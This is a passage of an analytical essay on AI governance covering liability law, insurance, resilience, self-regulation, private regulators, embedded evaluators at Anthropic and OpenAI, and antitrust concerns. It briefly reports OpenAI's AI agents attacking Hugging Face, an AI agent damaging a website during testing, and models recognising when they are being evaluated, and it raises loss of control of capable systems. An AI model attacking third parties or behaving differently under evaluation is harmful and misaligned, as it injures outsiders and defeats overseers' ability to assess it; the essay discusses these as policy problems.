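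Estimating the award is a deeper problem, because a court would have to decide how likely a catastrophe had been when none had happened and nobody has a theory of the model's behaviour. Liability was supposed to make this kind of prediction unnecessary. The court would at least have a real incident to study, unlike a regulator examining a new model.

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues that liability addresses the core problem, which is that developers expose other people to risks they do not pay for. Weil is responding to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see liability mainly as a way to fill gaps until lawmakers create proper regulation. His argument is strong for harms that companies can pay for or that give warning, but much weaker for a catastrophe with no near misses beforehand. Weil is unsure whether any politically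 viable policy would greatly reduce the risk of such a catastrophe.

### What insurance can and cannot do

Compulsory insurance is another way to deal with companies that cannot pay. If the law required the $500 million company to insure against the full $10 billion loss, an insurer would pay out $100 million on average and would charge at least that much. The precaution would reduce the average payout to $50 million. An insurer that could verify the precaution would lower the premium, so the company would spend $5 million on it to save $50 million.

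Scherer mentions compulsory insurance as a more market-oriented alternative to his own plan. Weil combines it with strict liability and punitive damages. In a talk announced by Harvard College (2026), he proposed insurance requirements that increase with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. Someone would have to measure those capabilities before release, so this part of his scheme needs advance testing too.

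Insurers price car insurance using records of millions of past accidents. They have no such record for catastrophes caused by AI and would have to rely on the same imperfect tests as regulators. Unlike a regulator, an insurer loses its own money if it is too optimistic. But like the developer, an insurer is a limited company, and a $10 trillion loss would bankrupt both.

Even moderate losses are hard to insure if they happen together. Suppose 1,000 employers each have a 1 per cent chance each year of a $1 million claim over their hiring software. If the claims are independent, the insurer will pay about $10 million a year and will exceed $20 million less than once in 500 years. If all the employers use copies of one model that fails everywhere at once, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in a bad one. The average annual payout is the same, but the insurer needs far more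 money in reserve.

By 2026 parts of the insurance industry were moving to exclude AI risks from ordinary policies, while specialist cover for those risks was growing. In January Verisk, whose standard wordings many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley had drafted a much broader exclusion for policies such as those that protect company directors. Munich Re had insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses caused by faulty chatbots and other AI tools. These specialist policies cover limited commercial losses and would not pay for a catastrophe.

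The American nuclear industry shows how a government can make very large risks partly insurable. Under a 1957 law, reactor operators must buy private insurance, now $500 million per site, and after a larger accident they all contribute to a common fund of about $16 billion. In return, the law limits their liability, so if total losses exceed the fund, victims depend on Congress for the rest. A similar pool for frontier AI developers would give each company a reason to watch the others' safety, since all would pay for one company's accident.

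### Proving the cause and waiting for judgment

Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but the victim must still prove that the system caused the harm. This is easy when a robot breaks someone's arm, but much harder when a criminal has followed a chatbot's advice that was also available in a textbook. Hiring raises a different problem, because if a biased tool wrongly rejects 40 women who applied for one job, at most one of them would have got it, and probably nobody can say which.

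Rejected applicants can pool their evidence. In February 2023, a man who said he had applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs sued Workday, whose software screens applications, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability (*Mobley v. Workday*). In May 2025, a federal court in California allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age claim, but it had not yet decided whether the software discriminated. An employer or vendor may replace its model several times during such a case.

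Scherer predicted these delays. Judges have to wait for someone to sue, each decision settles only one dispute, and courts elsewhere do not have to follow it. Many cases never produce a decision. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to bring product liability claims against the company behind Character.AI, a chatbot that her son had used before his death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective.

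Liability works best alongside some advance regulation, because rules that apply before harm occurs can make these lawsuits easier to win. For example, the logs that the AI Act requires could show which version of a tool rejected an applicant and what information it used.

Thalidomide is the best-known example of harm that compensation cannot repair. British doctors prescribed the drug from 1958 to 1961, and families began suing its distributor, Distillers, in 1962. The company denied that it should have foreseen harm to unborn children. Sixty-two children settled in 1968 for 40 per cent of what they would have received if they had won. Most of the others had to wait for a settlement of about £20 million in 1973, when the youngest were about eleven.

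The United States largely escaped because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, repeatedly refused to approve the drug without better evidence of its safety. A rule that made the manufacturer prove safety before sale protected thousands of children from a danger nobody had yet identified.

### Liability law at the end of 2026

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate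 the AI Act, about the gaps that the withdrawal left and the case for new rules.

A revised Product Liability Directive will apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes the manufacturer liable for defects without proof of fault. Because opaque systems can make defects hard to prove, the directive also eases the victim's burden of proof. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the victim shows that this is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company must then disprove it.

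The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so if a hiring tool unfairly rejects a woman, she will still have to rely on discrimination law. Manufacturers can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law removes this defence. Developers of opaque models may well try to use the defence.

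Another gap is that the directive does not make a manufacturer liable for a product it has not yet put on the market or into use. A third party whose website an AI agent damaged during a test would therefore depend on national law. Jahangir reports that incidents with AI agents have intensified the debate over who should pay when a system causes harm during testing.

In the United States, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). This would cover Scherer's concern that a system might do something its designers never planned. The CLAIM Act, a bill from Representative Lori Trahan, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable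 For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want makers and users of advanced models to face criminal as well as civil liability. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026.

### Preparing society for failures

Regulation before release and liability after harm both focus on the companies that make or use AI, whereas resilience is about the people and institutions that AI might harm. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, defines resilience as "the capacity of a system to withstand and adapt to harm."

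In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call resilience the most neglected defence against the dangers of AI. They place themselves between people who expect superintelligence to sweep existing institutions aside and people who want to protect those institutions from change. They expect AI to transform society at a pace that depends mainly on how quickly people and organisations adapt. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that do not depend on making every model safe or keeping it from people who would misuse it.

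According to the Knight essay, restrictions on releasing a model achieve only a short delay, because open-weight models are at most months behind the most capable ones. Enforcing the restrictions for longer would require governments to control who may publish models and perhaps research, and one discovery that made training much cheaper could still defeat such a system. The essay argues that better defences where harm would occur work against any model, whoever made it.

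Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is computer security. When viruses and worms spread through the internet, governments did not restrict access to computers. Software companies improved their products, repaired faults faster and paid outsiders who reported weaknesses. Programs that find such weaknesses far faster than any person have been freely available for years, and defenders have made good use of them. Kapoor and Narayanan want similar help with defence for schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, which often cannot afford it. They admit that the earlier transition was painful and that teenagers could take down major websites.

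*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) sorts adaptation measures by whether they avoid a harmful use of AI, defend against it or remedy its effects. In scams that use AI to imitate a relative's voice, for example, the threat of prison may deter some attempts, a bank can defend customers by delaying unusual payments, and a refund is a remedy.

Resilience appeals to anyone persuaded by the arguments about opacity and testing, because a hospital can prepare for wrong advice from software without knowing why the advice will be wrong. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals after doing well in its developer's tests. Such a tool will do much less harm in a hospital whose nurses still check patients for sepsis themselves. In hiring,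 resilience might mean that employers keep some recruiters and do not all buy the same model, so that an applicant whom one tool misjudges has a fair chance elsewhere.

Governments have done little to encourage resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan think this is because it requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while restricting a few AI companies takes only one decision and places the burden on the firms that created the danger. Meanwhile, organisations are becoming more dependent on AI. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that AI is rapidly becoming part of the core operation of America's critical infrastructure, and that its adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks.

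### Harms that society cannot absorb

Resilience works best against harms that are limited and leave time to learn. The journalist Derek Thompson, to whom the Knight essay replies, argues that AI is different because it can develop dangerous abilities that even its developers did not expect. Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree, noting that an attacker can use a new model at once, even though a business may take years to reorganise itself around AI.

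A pandemic leaves very little time to respond. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020, and regulators authorised the first thoroughly tested vaccines that December. This was extraordinarily fast, but more than 1.5 million people had already died. If someone used AI to design a deadlier virus, society might survive, but it would have absorbed the harm only in a very weak sense.

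Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, and that governments can intervene at those stages. They recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking access to dangerous materials. These are good proposals, and they do not require understanding any model. But they are meant to stop an attack before it starts, so they are advance regulation of DNA suppliers instead of AI developers.

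Suppliers can't block every catastrophe an AI system might cause. If people permanently lost control of a very capable system, there might be no later chance to intervene, no court able to award damages and no institution left to adapt. Anyone who considers this a real possibility has to act before release, even with imperfect tests. The objection that a restriction gains only a few months is then weak, because hospitals and power companies could use those months to strengthen their defences.

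## Self-regulation and private regulators

A government has to know which models are dangerous before it can hold them back, and many of the people best able to judge work for the companies that build them. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, write that legislatures and regulators lack the technical knowledge to turn public demands into legal requirements for AI. Some proposals therefore leave oversight to the companies, and others give it to private bodies that can hire the same experts.

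### The case for soft law

Soft law for AI includes much more than ethical principles. Hadfield and Clark cite a count of 634 programmes by 2019, about a tenth of them technical standards. Since 2023 the largest developers have also published safety frameworks, in which each company names the dangerous abilities it will test its models for and the safeguards it will add if it finds them.

Soft law has advantages over legislation. A company can revise its own framework in a week, whereas Colorado spent two years on an AI law that it replaced before applying it. The company's engineers also learn what a new model can do before outsiders do. The company can follow one policy in every country where it operates, without waiting for governments to agree on a treaty.

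Voluntary rules can also give legislators something to copy. Developers wrote the first safety frameworks voluntarily, and California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow one.

Industry standards have worked best where everyone wanted roughly the same thing. Hadfield and Clark cite screw threads and steel rails, where manufacturers gained from parts that fitted together and the public had little reason to object. Fairness in hiring is different, because applicants and employers may want different things. An international standards body published a technical report on bias in AI in 2021. But Hadfield and Clark consider engineers the wrong people to define discrimination, which courts and specialised regulators normally judge case by case.

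### Whether companies keep their promises

In 2023 leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping these commitments. The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 per cent.

The companies did worst on their promise to protect model weights from theft, with an average score of 17 per cent. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54 per cent.

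A company that scored zero may have protected its weights well and published nothing about it, perhaps to avoid helping thieves. But outsiders could not tell such a company from a careless one. The study recommends that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify.

### Waiting for evidence of harm

Supporters of a free market in AI think governments should not rush to replace these promises with law. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, set out the general case in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argued that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that anyone who wants to restrict one should first show that it does serious harm. In his view, rules written in advance are often based on imagined dangers, and nobody sees the useful products they prevent. He would have courts deal with actual harm under existing laws on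 fraud, discrimination and defective products, and leave much of the rest to soft law.

The US government took a similar view in 2020, when it told its agencies to avoid "unnecessarily precautionary approaches to regulation" of AI.

This is mainly an argument about costs, and it would apply even if engineers understood every weight in a model. Its weakness is that harm often goes unnoticed, as it does when hiring software wrongly rejects someone. A government that waited for evidence of harm would have to require records or audits to get any, and those requirements are a form of regulation.

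Waiting is also dangerous if the first clear evidence might be a catastrophe. Thierer accepts precautions against catastrophic and irreversible harm, but wants strong evidence that the danger is real. People who fear losing control of AI disagree with him about how much evidence is enough.

### How a regulatory market would work

Hadfield and Clark reject both self-regulation and detailed government rules. When they wrote, Hadfield was a law professor with a position at OpenAI, and Clark worked at Anthropic, which he had co-founded. They propose a regulatory market, in which companies must buy oversight from private regulators that the government licenses. For hiring tools, it might work as follows:

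1. The government sets the required outcome, for example that hiring tools must not have an unjustifiable disparate impact on protected groups.
2. Private bodies, which may be businesses or non-profit organisations, apply for licences. Each has to show that its methods achieve the outcome.
3. The law obliges every vendor to buy the services of a licensed regulator. The vendor can choose which one and can switch later.
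4. The private regulator sets requirements for its customers, monitors them and penalises breaches. It might, for instance, use software of its own to check a sample of each day's rankings.
5. The government measures the results among each regulator's customers. If they miss the required outcome, it can restrict, suspend or revoke the regulator's licence.

Private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency. In theory they could not compete by being lenient, because the government would set the required outcome and revoke the licence of any regulator that missed it. The scheme is mainly meant to give investors a reason to fund research into better methods, since a regulator that found a cheaper way to detect bias would win customers. Hadfield and Clark doubt that public agencies would develop such methods even if they could recruit the engineers.

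The government would also have fewer bodies to watch, perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. Elected politicians would decide what counts as an acceptable result, a decision the EU has largely left to committees and providers.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adapts the idea to the most capable models. It suggests that lawmakers could set specific targets once they had more data about real harms. One possible target is the number of incidents in which a company's models cause injury or damage property. Until then, the government would have no agreed results to judge a private regulator by, and being lenient would be a good way for a regulator to attract customers.

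### Measuring what a private regulator achieves

The scheme depends on whether the government can measure outcomes. Opaque models do not make this impossible, because people can count accidents without knowing what caused them. Suppose the law tolerates one serious accident per million trips by self-driving cars, and the cars under one private regulator make ten million trips a year. At that rate, the government should expect about ten serious accidents a year. If there are 20, something is probably wrong, since chance alone would produce that many in only about one year in 300.

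This method fails for rare disasters. Suppose the developers under a careful regulator have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and those under a lax one have a 5 per cent chance. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is:

careful regulator: 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90%

lax regulator: 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

After ten years without incident, the government would therefore still know very little about which kind of regulator it had licensed. It would have to judge the regulators by their methods instead, such as how they test models for dangerous abilities. But the government turned to private regulators because it lacked expertise, and it would need much of that expertise to judge their methods well. Experts do not have a reliable method to offer either. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an overview by an American digital rights group, calls it "notoriously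 difficult" to construct evaluations that measure what assessors want to know. It is even harder when models can recognise that they are being tested.

Bias in hiring is common enough to measure, but the government would first have to decide how to measure fairness. Otherwise each private regulator would have to guess which differences were "unjustifiable".

Competition could also discourage private regulators from looking for anything the government does not measure. If officials checked results only by sex and race, a regulator that also tested for bias against disabled applicants would have higher costs and might lose customers to one that did not.

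### When the regulated company pays

Hadfield and Clark themselves cite credit rating agencies as a warning. These private companies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but since the 1970s borrowers have mostly paid for them. A bank that wanted to sell bundles of mortgages could therefore take its business to another agency if it expected a poor rating. American financial rules also required many investors to rely on ratings from approved agencies, so demand for ratings stayed high even if they were unreliable.

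The official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had given its highest rating in 2006, by which time the agency had already collected its fees.

Hadfield and Clark blame the rating agencies' protection from liability and the lack of formal government oversight, which their scheme is meant to supply. But measuring outcomes would not have been enough. While house prices rose, few borrowers defaulted, so lax ratings looked accurate for years. A private regulator of AI could look successful for the same reason until the first serious failure.

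Their second warning is the Boeing 737 MAX. The US aviation regulator had let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the aircraft. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. According to Hadfield and Clark, government inspectors repeatedly reported before the crashes that the regulator's oversight was inadequate.

The way auditors are paid can greatly affect how truthfully they report. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues studied factories that chose and paid their own pollution auditors. These auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors then reported more truthfully,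 and the factories polluted less.

A government could pay AI auditors in the same way, but it would have to give up part of the regulatory market. If officials assign the auditors, companies cannot reward better or cheaper ones by switching to them.

Private regulators of frontier AI would also have few customers. A regulator with three developers as customers would lose about a third of its income if one left. Hadfield and Clark accept that competition among regulators would be difficult to sustain in a field with only two or three companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* suggests requiring regulators' staff to sell their shares in AI companies, keeping people who recently worked in the industry off the boards, and limiting the proportion of staff who come from it. These rules would make a regulator more independent, but the last two would also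 exclude some of the people who know most about the models.

A regulatory market suits hiring tools better than frontier models because there are many vendors and employers, and officials can compare selection rates every year.

### Independent verification in American states

In 2026 three American states passed laws on private auditors of AI. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* summarises the laws. The coalition advised lawmakers on the Illinois and California measures and supports such auditing.

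| Law | What it does | Must companies hire an auditor? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Tells a state agency to set criteria for approving "independent verification organizations" | No |
| California AB 1405 | Creates a register of AI auditors and bars unregistered ones from offering audits | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year | Yes |
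| Virginia HB 797 | Asks a state commission to recommend a law on licensing auditors | No |

SB 813 changed greatly in the legislature. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the March 2025 version would have protected companies from civil lawsuits over harm caused by an AI model or application if a private body chosen by the attorney general had certified it. If that body had certified it by mistake, victims would have had no claim against the developer. Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*, a commentary from a free-market think tank, welcomed the bill's voluntary approach but warned lawmakers not to set expectations too early about what AI regulations should exist.

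Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much weaker law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, on 9 September 2026. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria and decide how it will suspend or remove an organisation's approval. Companies do not have to hire an approved organisation, and they gain no immunity if they do. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a passed audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

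The company under assessment may still pay the verifier. The law requires the agency to consider whether fees are at market rates and independent of the result. This would stop a developer from paying a bonus for a favourable report, but the developer could still choose a different verifier the next year, as the banks could with credit rating agencies.

None of these laws creates a regulatory market. California will approve verifiers without requiring anyone to use them, while Illinois requires audits. None of the laws sets outcomes that the government would measure to tell a good verifier from a bad one.

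### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested a frontier model only when it was finished and about to be released. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. A developer may use a model internally long before releasing it, and much of the danger depends on how well the company monitors it during that time. Apollo's main example is an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The cause arose much earlier in development than outsiders usually test. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, since it tests models for developers and wanted to work inside their companies.

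In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made a similar promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a non-profit evaluator, had started work. In November OpenAI made agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms of these arrangements vary considerably.

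| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and time | Six people; ongoing | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | "Employee-like", with company equipment and internal tools | Limited by agreed rules; covers training, evaluations and internal use | A handful of models, selected evaluations and records of earlier tests |
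| What it may publish | Its conclusions, and the fact that Anthropic redacted something | Public reports, and an account of the limits on its work | Findings about released models only |

Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can remove confidential information. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's first report from inside the company, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. Readers know that evidence is missing and roughly what kind, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it.

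The arrangement has already produced a public disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but METR thought it plausible that the models had crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. A company that assesses itself can interpret its thresholds generously without anyone noticing, but in this case an outside reviewer noticed and was allowed to disagree publicly.

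METR cannot make Anthropic act. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal powers and the bank cannot remove them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

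OpenAI's terms are stricter. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves which of Transluce's staff can take part and decides on any request for more access. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though Apollo considers these the models most in need of outside scrutiny. The full findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will tell the public which requests OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions.

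NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts these terms with Altman's promise of "employee level" access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme and praises the choice of evaluators, but calls the programme a retreat from that promise. He thinks it may satisfy the separate White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. A company can thus keep a loosely worded commitment while falling short of a stronger one. Outsiders noticed the difference in this case only because Altman had used specific words.

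Funding also limits the evaluators' independence. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, but OpenAI covers its computing costs. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack used $400,000 worth of AI processing, on credits that OpenAI had paid for. An evaluator that relies on donations would struggle to afford many such inquiries, and a developer that disliked the results could decline to fund the next one.

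### The antitrust problem

Even a developer that wants to be careful may fear falling behind its rivals. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. If all the companies agreed to slow down together, none would fall behind, but competition law generally forbids agreements between rivals to compete less.

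On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate in slowing AI development. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that six days later four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued the companies in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the country, and argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable.

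The plaintiffs object to rivals replacing competition with "collective restraint", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They do not object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

They will have to prove that there was an agreement, and four executives who endorse the same idea in public have not necessarily made one. But if the court finds an agreement, good intentions may not make it legal. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered an engineers' association that had banned its members from competing on price. The association argued that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court replied that competition law does not allow the argument that competition itself is dangerous, and that only Congress could make an exception.

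Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and suggested that the US government mediate the companies' discussions "or at least enable" them. A voluntary agreement to slow down may need a government's permission to begin. A law that imposed the same limit on every developer would avoid this problem, because the companies would not have to agree on anything among themselves.

### Difficulties that private regulators inherit

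Private regulators can offer higher salaries than a public agency and can change their methods without waiting for a parliament. This is a good answer to the complaint that officials know too little and legislators act too slowly.

Private regulation leaves other difficulties unsolved. A law that requires companies to buy oversight must still define which companies it covers, so a vendor could still try to escape it by renaming its product. Someone who downloads an open-weight model to commit fraud will not hire a private regulator. And a private auditor who examines a model has the same incomplete tests and unreadable weights as a public one.

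The state is also still responsible for enforcement. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that their scheme is only as good as the government's ability and willingness to regulate. In New York City, the job of revoking a licence might go to the same department that barely enforced Local Law 144.
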